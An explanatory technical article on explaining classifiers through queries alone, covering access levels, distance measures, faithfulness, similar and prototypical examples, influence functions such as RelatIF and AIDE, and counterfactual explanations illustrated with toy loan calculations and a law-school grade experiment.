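# Explaining classifiers from the outside: examples, counterfactuals, input changes and badly handled classes

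## What does it mean to explain a classifier from the outside?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters do this with emails, diagnostic systems with medical scans and credit models with loan applications. Most classifiers today are trained on data, by a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the known answers for a large set of examples. Doctors using MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, could ask which hand-written rule led to a diagnosis. A neural network with millions of weights contains no such rule, and people can rarely work out from the weights why a particular loan application failed.

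An investigator can study a classifier without examining its internals by submitting inputs, recording the outputs and working out what the outputs depend on. This is called black-box access, and it has four main uses: explaining a prediction by showing comparable cases, finding a change to the input that would alter the output, measuring how much the input can change before the output does, and finding the kinds of input on which the classifier fails.

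### Labels, scores and the decision boundary

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) defines a classifier as a function b that maps a record x to a label b(x). The record consists of features, which are measured properties of the input, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. Many classifiers compute a score for every class, often a probability, and output the highest-scoring class as the label.

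Take a toy loan rule, with all amounts in thousands of dollars:

score = income − 2 × debt; approve if the score is at least 20

The application form also includes years at the current address, which the rule does not use. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 40 − 30 = 10, so the lender refuses the loan.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. On a chart of income against debt, the toy rule's boundary is the straight line where income equals 20 plus twice the debt. The refused applicant is on one side of this line, and someone with the same debt and an income of 50 is exactly on it, which is just enough for approval. An image classifier's boundary may bend and fold through thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel. Nobody can draw such a boundary, so an outside investigator learns its shape by querying the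 classifier one input at a time.

Scores make that work much easier. Suppose the investigator raises the applicant's debt from 15 to 16 and the score drops from 10 to 8. She has learned how heavily debt counts from one extra query. If the lender returns only labels, she gets a refusal both times and learns almost nothing. She then has to change a feature until the label switches. For instance, she could try incomes of 60 (approved), 45 (refused) and 52 (approved) to close in on the threshold of 50.

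### What each method needs

Besides outputs, an investigator may also have data or the model itself. In the table, a gradient lists, for each feature, how steeply the score changes when that feature changes slightly.

| The investigator has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Labels for inputs of her choice | Checking whether a change flips the output; searching for flips by trial and error |
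| Scores for those inputs | Measuring effects too small to flip the label; steering a search by the score |
| Test data with correct labels | Measuring accuracy, overall and for each class or group |
| Training data | Showing similar, typical or contrasting cases from the data behind the model |
| Weights and gradients | Fast searches for changes that flip the output; comparing inputs inside the model's hidden layers; with the training data, tracing a prediction to influential examples |

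The rows do not form a strict hierarchy. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses but neither the model's weights nor its training data.

Methods within one family can differ a good deal in how much access to the model they need. Counterfactual explanations present a changed input that gets a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) reviews the algorithms that find them and sorts these algorithms by access. Some need the complete internals, most use gradients, and a smaller group needs only the prediction function, for example genetic algorithms that mutate candidate inputs and keep the promising ones. Example-based explanations vary just as much. The simplest way to find a similar case is to compare raw inputs, but Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural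 Example-Based Explainability* that this reveals more about the data than about the model. Researchers therefore often measure similarity in the network's last hidden layer, which requires access to the internals.

A method can need access to a model's internals even if its paper has "black box" in the title. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) computes its counterfactuals with ADAM, an optimiser that follows gradients. The applicant can use the result without knowing anything about the model, but whoever runs the computation needs access to its internals. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) traces predictions back to the training examples most responsible for them, which requires the training data, gradients and some second-derivative information. In both titles, "black box" means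 a model that people find hard to understand, not one whose internals they cannot access.

Even writers who use "black box" to describe access draw the line in different places. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log-probabilities, a form of score, as grey-box access. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) call a commercial image classifier that returns only probabilities a black box in the strictest sense. In their method, a language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, the classifier scores the picture, and the language model revises the description to raise the score. After many rounds, the best-scoring words describe what the classifier associates with a class, and the investigator has needed no data. LIME, a widely used explanation method, can also run under black-box conditions, although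 *UNBOX* says it cannot. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to query the classifier on altered inputs, and a probability or even a bare yes or no is enough.

It also matters whether the investigator can choose which inputs to test. Guidotti and colleagues raised this question in 2018 but set it aside because they found too little research on it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) studies an auditor who gets the classifier's outputs and explanations only at randomly drawn data points. In the toy case, she might have a thousand past decisions but no two applicants who differ only in debt.

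### One prediction or the whole model

A global explanation describes the classifier's overall logic, and a local explanation accounts for its output on one input. For the toy rule, the global explanation is the formula itself. A local explanation might be that the applicant, whose debt is 15, would have needed an income of 50. This is right for anyone with a debt of 15, but wrong for someone with a debt of 5, who needs only 30, and for someone with a debt of 25, who needs 70.

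LIME produces local explanations, and on a text it works as follows:

1. Delete words at random from the text, many times over, to get a set of altered versions.
2. Submit each version to the classifier and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the versions that remain closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of words.

The explanation is the handful of words and their weights. It describes the classifier near this one text and may not hold elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse.

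A local explanation can still give reason to doubt the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME needed only the classifier's outputs to explain the label of one post, and the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Confirming the problem required the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

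### How far apart are two inputs?

Saying "near this one text" requires a way to measure how far apart two inputs are, as does any claim about a small change or a similar case. Three simple measures are common, and all start from the size of the difference between the two inputs on each feature. L1 distance is the sum of these differences. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity distance is the largest single difference.

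The choice affects which cases count as close. Here are two approved applicants and their distances from the refused one, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 15:

| | Income | Debt | Score | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 40 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Applicant B | 43 | 11 | 21 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

A is nearer by L1, B is nearer by L-infinity, and they are equally near by L2. So "the most similar person who got the loan" is not defined until someone picks a distance measure. With images, a limit on L-infinity distance restricts how much any one pixel may change but lets every pixel change a little, while a limit on L1 distance restricts the total change across all pixels.

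Units matter as well. If the lender recorded income in dollars and debt in thousands of dollars, differences in income would outweigh differences in every other feature. Wachter and colleagues deal with this by dividing each difference by a measure of how widely that feature varies across the data. This is a sensible choice, but other choices give different neighbours.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

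*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If the lender told the refused applicant that she had not lived at her address long enough, she would probably believe it, since lenders care about stability. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because adding ten years to her address history leaves the score at 10.

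Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and so catch more of the model's errors, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

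It is hard to check from the outside whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. One program could implement the toy rule by subtraction and another by looking up every combination of income and debt in a table, and no query would tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning, but these two programs give a reason to doubt that. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more modest test, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An outside investigator can check this, though whether it is enough is disputed.

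Some explanations are small models that make predictions. For these, Guidotti and colleagues directly measure fidelity, which is how well the explanation's predictions match the classifier's. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth, so a faithful explanation of a bad classifier reproduces its mistakes.

Most explanations name only a few important features, and measures of their faithfulness can then conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two common tests, among others. Comprehensiveness removes the named features and checks that the score falls. Sufficiency keeps only the named features and checks that the score stays high. The paper proves that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

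In their credit example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method based on Shapley values splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. "These were your main reasons" accurately describes the shares of the score, but it would mislead an applicant deciding what to fix first. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incomplete as a requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to show, and the example supports this. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and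 that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs.

### What an applicant, a developer and an auditor want to know

The refused applicant has one label and usually can't submit further applications to test the classifier. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation could help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. They wrote in 2017 that EU data protection law contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) has since announced its ruling on an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator turned away after an automated credit check. The court ruled that such a person is entitled to an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision.

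US creditors must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A notice that gave the toy applicant's address history as a reason would break that rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the duty still stands. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the creditor had her facts right, and what would have changed the decision.

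A developer can usually inspect the model's internals. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that full access is more realistic for people who explain models than for people who attack them, though the research literature tends to assume the opposite. The developer of the newsgroup classifier would want to know whether it gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, which inputs it fails on, and what to change in the data or the training.

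The auditor tends to arrive late and with the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the external regulator, brought in after an incident, as the typical investigator who has only inputs and outputs. The auditor cares less about one refusal than about whether the classifier fails some classes, or some groups of people, far more often than others. Wachter and colleagues, although interested in individual explanations, thought large-scale statistics were the better tool for finding systematic bias. She also wants to know whether the reasons the lender gives its applicants match what its model does.

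## What can similar, typical and influential examples show?

A lender could answer the refused applicant by showing her other people's applications. It might pick the past applicant most like her, a few applicants typical of the whole dataset, or the training examples that contributed most to her refusal. Each choice needs a different calculation, and some of these do not use the model.

### Similar cases

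A nearest-neighbour explanation consists of the training example closest to the input, or of the k closest. It has an easy form to follow: the lender refused you, as it refused this very similar person. But everything depends on what counts as close. Suppose the applicant has lived at her address for 2 years, and the lender has two past cases on file:

| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Outcome | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
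|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 15 | 2 | Refused | | |
| Applicant C | 48 | 12 | 2 | Approved | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Applicant D | 41 | 16 | 12 | Refused | 10.1 | 2.2 |

The plain distance is L2 distance over all three features. It makes C the nearest neighbour, so the lender would be explaining a refusal with an approval. The weighted distance first multiplies each difference by that feature's weight in the toy rule, which is 1 for income, 2 for debt and 0 for years at the address. D is far closer by this measure, and it was also refused.

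A neural network has no short list of weights to reuse, but Poché and colleagues describe several substitutes. Some methods compare activations, the numbers that the network's hidden units produce for each input. Others extract one weight per feature from the trained network and use those weights for every query, while others calculate new weights for each query. Poché and colleagues find that no method is clearly best. *Obtaining example based explanations from deep neural networks* (2025) found that the choice of layer can greatly affect accuracy even among methods that compare activations.

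Feature weights can be computed separately for each query without access to the network's internals. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) describes how Nugent and Cunningham did this in 2005. Their method fitted a linear model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the query, as LIME did eleven years later. LIME presents that model's coefficients as the explanation, whereas Nugent and Cunningham used them to weight the nearest-neighbour search and presented a real case. This approach must run the network on a new batch of altered inputs for each query, which takes a lot of computation when there are many queries or the inputs are as large as images.

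*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "twin system" for a neural network paired with a separate case-based reasoner, usually a nearest-neighbour search over the same dataset. The network makes the prediction, and the reasoner explains it using information from the network, such as feature weights. The 2019 overview counts 21 earlier systems that fit this description.

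Their own method for finding similar cases compares what they call feature contributions. A contribution is a hidden unit's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the unit to the predicted class. A unit may be very active on an image but have almost no connection to the predicted class. Such a unit would still push a search on activations towards training images that excite it, but it has little effect on a search on contributions.

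In one of their examples, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 1. The twin retrieves a training image of a 1 that is close to the 6 in the network's internal space. A developer can then see how the network might have confused them, but she still has to guess which strokes mattered. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person may assume colour makes them similar when the model relies on shape. If the training data are sparse around the query, even the nearest neighbour may be too far away to explain much.

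The twin can also make predictions by copying the label of the nearest cases. These match the network's predictions better when the search uses contributions. But matching outputs can come from different reasoning, as with the two programs that implement the toy rule, so Keane and colleagues go further than the result supports when they take it as evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision process.

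### Typical cases

A prototype is a data point that is typical of a dataset or class. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset, and that people also need criticisms, which are data points the prototypes represent badly. The paper's algorithm, MMD-critic, finds both prototypes and criticisms.

It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. A common choice gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel makes it possible to measure how well a set Z of m prototypes represents a set X of n data points, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

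MMD²(X, Z) = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity within the data, which is fixed. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many data points. The third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. A lower total means a better summary. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Choose how many prototypes and criticisms to find.
2. Add the data point that lowers MMD² the most, and repeat until there are enough prototypes.
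3. For every remaining point, compute the witness function, which is the point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes.
4. Pick as criticisms the points where the witness function is furthest from zero, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

Suppose a lender's file contains four students, four homeowners and two farmers, and the kernel is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. MMD² is 0.56 with a single student as the prototype and 0.96 with a single farmer, so the algorithm starts with a student (or, equally, a homeowner). Adding a second student would leave MMD² at 0.56, adding a farmer would lower it to 0.26, and adding a homeowner would lower it to 0.06, so the second prototype is a homeowner. The witness function is now −0.1 for students and homeowners, whom the two prototypes slightly over-represent, and 0.2 for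 farmers, whom they miss, so the first criticism is a farmer. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had already used the witness function similarly, to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data.

Choosing one prototype at a time may miss the best set. Kim and colleagues prove that this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the objective's best possible value, but only for certain kernels. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on the paper, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, give the condition. With ten data points, the similarity between any two different points must be at most 1/1177 of a point's similarity to itself, and with a thousand points the limit is about one in a billion. Such a kernel treats almost all points as unrelated. The proof does not cover more useful kernels, though the greedy method may still do well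 with them, as it does in the loan example.

The criticisms for photographs of two dog breeds included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion and in costumes. The researchers also ran a pilot study in which four participants decided which of six related groups, such as red fox or kit fox, a new photo belonged to. Each participant answered 18 scored questions.

| What participants saw for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
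|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images, same number | 55% | 1.31 |
| A large set of raw images | 56% | 1.86 |

Chosen examples did much better than random ones. The gain from adding criticisms is much less certain. The gap of 12.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because four people took part and the standard deviations were 20 and 41 points. Jitkrittum also lists the number of participants among the open questions. Later experiments on how examples affect people's judgement have been larger.

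*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends the method by giving each prototype a weight. In the loan file, a student, a homeowner and a farmer with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 represent the data perfectly, whereas three equal weights leave a small discrepancy. ProtoDash also drops the restrictive condition on the kernel, which weakens its guarantee, and it can search one dataset for prototypes of another. Gurumoorthy et al. used this search on a retailer's records to find the ordinary customers who best represented members of its loyalty scheme. Of the 100 customers with the highest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year.

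None of these calculations involves a classifier. If the lender replaced its model with a coin toss, the student, the homeowner and the farmer would still be the prototypes. Prototypes explain the data, and they explain the model only if its outputs or internal representations are used to choose or analyse them. The simplest way to use the model, which Poché and colleagues describe, is to run the prototypes and criticisms through it and look for mistakes. An auditor with black-box access could do this, and the farmers would be a good place to start. Another way is to select prototypes using the model's internal representations. In a talk on MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues listed kernels that depend on the model as future work.

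### A prototype surrogate for language models

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, a method for explaining a large language model that classifies texts, for example hotel reviews as positive or negative. It trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the language model's labels, and it needs no correct labels. The surrogate splits a review into sentences, turns each sentence into a vector and compares it with a set of prototype vectors learned during this training. Each prototype comes with the training sentence nearest to it, so that people can see what it stands for.

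In the paper's example, the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive total is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative", so the surrogate labels the review positive.

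This arithmetic explains the surrogate exactly. Whether it also describes the language model depends on how closely the two agree, because when their labels differ, the arithmetic explains a decision that the model did not make. Across four datasets and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all since overtaken by newer ones, the surrogate matched the model's label 89.6% of the time on average. Agreement was above 98% for two of the models on hotel reviews but only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopaedia topics.

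Wei and colleagues also tested whether the sentences that the surrogate ranks highest affect the language model's prediction. They measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's score falls when the parts named by an explanation are removed. ProtoSurE averaged 0.192, and the best of four standard attribution methods averaged 0.138. The advantage was small on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, where removing the top-ranked sentence flipped the label in 19.7% of cases with ProtoSurE and 18.8% with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

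The surrogate needs little training data. On hotel reviews, it reached 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B after training on 128 examples, compared with 98.4% after 1,024. The standard version also uses scores for how much each word mattered to the language model, computed from the model's gradients. Leaving these scores out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point, so the method should lose little agreement under black-box access.

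### Influential cases

A similar training example may have had no effect on the prediction. To measure the effect directly, a developer could remove the example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Repeating this for every example takes far too much computation for most models, so influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

The estimate uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a given example. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, write the influence of training example i on a test case as:

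influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the model's weights, so it describes the direction and strength of the example's pull on them. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H converts this pull into a shift in the weights, which is small wherever the other examples constrain them strongly. Multiplying by g_test then converts the shift into a change in the loss on the test case. A positive result means the example helped with this prediction, and a negative one means it hurt.

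The influence estimate can be wrong even for a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts that everyone's income is the average of the training incomes, which are 10, 20, 30 and 100. It predicts 40. If it were retrained without the last example, it would predict 20. The influence estimate gives 25, because it measures the effect of reducing the example's importance very slightly and assumes that removing the example completely would have a proportionally larger effect.

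Deep networks pose a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley. According to Poché and colleagues, Basu and co-workers concluded that influence estimates for deep networks are fragile, while Bae and co-workers replied that the estimates approximate something other than the effect of removing a training example and retraining, and can still be useful for explanation.

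All of this requires the training data and the gradients. TracIn avoids the Hessian, but it needs copies of the model saved during training so that it can compare the gradients of the training example and the test case in each copy. Datamodels need no gradients, but they require training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear model that uses which examples were in the subset to predict the output on the test case. An outsider who can only query the classifier cannot use any of these methods.

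### Why outliers dominate

In the one-weight model, the income of 100 is 60 away from the average, and no other example is more than 30 away. It affects the weight most, so it is the most influential example for every applicant. The same happens in larger models, because mislabelled and unusual examples have a high loss. This usually comes with a large gradient, which shifts the whole model.

Barshan and colleagues found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Only 4,869 different images filled these 50,000 places, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. The most influential examples can look absurd. For a network that had correctly classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, they were Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan.

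Their correction, RelatIF, divides an example's influence by the total shift it causes in the weights. For example, a model might have two weights, of which only the first matters to the test case. An outlier shifts the weights by 3 and 4, and an ordinary example shifts them by 2 and 0. The outlier has the larger influence, 3 against 2. But its total shift is 5 (the L2 length of the two changes), so its RelatIF score is 3/5 = 0.6, while the ordinary example scores 2/2 = 1. RelatIF therefore picks the ordinary example, because its effect is more specific to this test case.

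On CIFAR-10, RelatIF filled the same 50,000 places with about 26,400 different images, and their average probability was above 0.9. For Vasyukov it returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov". Barshan and colleagues then checked the choices by actual retraining on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the top training example and trained the model again:

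| Method that chose the example | Rise in loss on the test digit | Total shift in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

RelatIF's examples had almost as much effect on the test digit and far less on the rest of the model. The nearest neighbour, measured by raw pixels, had about half the effect of the others, although the margins of error are wide. On CIFAR-10, the examples chosen by RelatIF and nearest-neighbour search overlapped by at most 5.6%. So a lender that shows the applicant her nearest neighbour should not claim that the neighbour's case led to her refusal.

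### When the outlier is the explanation

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* that removing outliers has a drawback. They compared influence functions, RelatIF, Datamodels and TracIn, partly on a classifier that tells photos of dogs from those of fish. All except RelatIF kept returning the same few ambiguous pictures. With two examples per explanation, influence functions used only 9.5% of the training set, while RelatIF used 37%. RelatIF's examples were also more similar to the image being explained, with an average similarity of 0.74 against 0.50.

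The researchers then planted rules in the training data of a spam filter to see whether the explanations would reveal them. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. After checking that the filter had learned the rule, they used each method to explain the filter's labels for new French messages. A good explanation should contain French training messages, with those labelled spam supporting the prediction and those labelled legitimate opposing it. Across the planted rules, 76% of the examples from influence functions fitted the relevant rule, compared with only 20% of RelatIF's. The conflicting labels had given the French messages a high loss, so RelatIF discarded them, even though they would have exposed the rule.

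Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, in *AIDE*, try to keep outliers only where they are relevant. AIDE computes ordinary influence, then sorts the most influential training examples by whether they help or hurt the prediction and by their label. For a message that the filter calls spam, this gives four groups:

| | Labelled spam | Labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the prediction | Support: "it looks like these" | Support by contrast: "a legitimate message would look like these" |
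| Hurts the prediction | Oppose by contrast: "spam usually looks like these" | Oppose: "it also looks like these" |

AIDE selects a few examples from each group for their high influence, similarity to the message and variety. The groups the user sees depend on her purpose. She gets the two supporting groups if the prediction is right and all four if it is wrong. If the case is ambiguous, she gets "support" and "oppose", to show her the arguments for each label. An outlier can appear only if it resembles the message.

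In the planted-rule test, this worked better than the alternatives. The first number in each cell is the share of supporting examples that followed the rule, and the second is the share of opposing examples that broke it:

| Method | French messages are spam | Short messages with "?" are spam | Messages with four digits in a row are legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
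| Influence functions | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Datamodels | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.15 |
| TracIn | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.31 |

The comparison doesn't include a plain nearest-neighbour search, so it is hard to tell how much of AIDE's lead comes from using influence. AIDE's final selection gives similarity four times the weight of influence, and a search for messages similar to a French one would probably return French messages without using influence.

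AIDE can also suggest why a prediction went wrong. For a photo of a fish that the classifier called a dog, the supporting and opposing examples all contained people, and the researchers found other photos of fish with people that the classifier also called dogs. This case does not establish whether rankings of training examples can reliably expose such misleading cues. In a survey of 33 volunteers, most said that AIDE's explanations helped them, but they saw no other method for comparison. The researchers have tested AIDE only on classifiers with two classes.

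Choosing a handful of examples from a long ranking is still a weak point. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) developed a score for whether a chosen set of training examples supports or undermines a model's output, and checked it by fine-tuning models. By this score, common ways of choosing the examples often did worse than picking them at random. They recommend balancing influence against how well the examples represent the rest. A similar concern with typical cases motivated MMD-critic.

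## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

The refused applicant may want to know what would have got her the loan, which other people's cases show only indirectly. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of her own application that the lender's model would approve. This version need not match anyone in the lender's files, so an algorithm has to construct it. Usually many versions would work, and the methods differ mainly in which one they look for and how much access to the model they need.

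### The objective

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that gives the output, the values that led to it, and other values that would have produced a different output if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, an idea they take from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed "if" statements by looking at the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true.

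A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. If a model gave Capricorns higher credit scores than other people, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be a correct explanation, even though the model's rule is foolish.

To find the changed input x′, Wachter and colleagues solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, and f(x′) is the model's score for the changed one.
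- y′ is the score the search is aiming for, so the first term penalises missing it.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, so the second term penalises large changes.
- λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with the distance.

Training a model adjusts its weights to fit the data. This search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. It solves the problem for one value of λ, raises λ and solves again, until the score is close enough to the target. For the toy applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and a target score of 20, the search with plain L1 distance cuts her debt, because each unit of debt is worth two points:

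| λ | Proposed debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.25 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 10.125 | 19.75 |
| 10 | 10.0125 | 19.975 |

The proposed debt approaches 10 but never reaches it, and the lender would refuse her in all three rows. Whoever computes the counterfactual therefore has to aim slightly past the boundary or check the proposal's validity, meaning whether it changes the output. This check takes one query.

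When the classifier is a neural network, the search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### The distance decides the advice

With plain L1 distance, cutting debt by 5 beats raising income by 10. But a change of 5 may be large for debts and small for incomes. The measure of spread that Wachter and colleagues use to rescale each feature is its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value:

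MADₖ = medianⱼ |Xⱼₖ − medianₗ(Xₗₖ)|

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Suppose also that the MAD of their debts is 2.5. The advice then reverses:

| Change | Plain L1 | MAD-weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 10 | 10 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| Cut debt by 5 | 5 | 5 / 2.5 = 2 |

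Both changes bring the score to exactly 20, so both are correct about the model. The MAD measures how much applicants differ from one another, which is only a rough guide to how hard a change would be for this applicant. A lender that chooses the distance measure also has some control over the advice.

Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD to the standard deviation because outliers affect it less. If the richest applicant earned 600 instead of 60, the MAD of the incomes would still be 10, while the standard deviation would rise from 14 to 226. But if more than half of the people share the same value, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so yes-or-no features often need separate treatment.

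They prefer L1 distance to L2 because it tends to change fewer features. With plain L2 distance, the closest counterfactual would raise the applicant's income by 2 and cut her debt by 4, since two moderate changes cover less straight-line distance than one larger change. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so splitting a change doesn't reduce the distance, and the closest counterfactual changes only her debt.

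### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tested these choices on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. Its inputs were a student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the LSAT entrance exam and race, which the dataset coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. A predicted score of 0 was average. For five people, the researchers asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average score. Below the row of predicted scores, each cell gives GPA, LSAT and race:

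| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.77 | −0.83 | −0.57 |
| Original | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
| Plain L2 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
| Plain L2, race 0 or 1 only | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
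| MAD-weighted L1, race 0 or 1 only | 3.1, 34.0, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Plain L2 distance gave everyone a meaningless value for race, such as 0.3 or −1. The researchers then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This produced nonsensical GPAs, including −1.6 and 8.4. GPAs vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in GPA counts as a small distance in raw units. Rescaling by each feature's spread brought the GPAs back to between 2.6 and 3.5, and the MAD-weighted L1 distance didn't change them at all.

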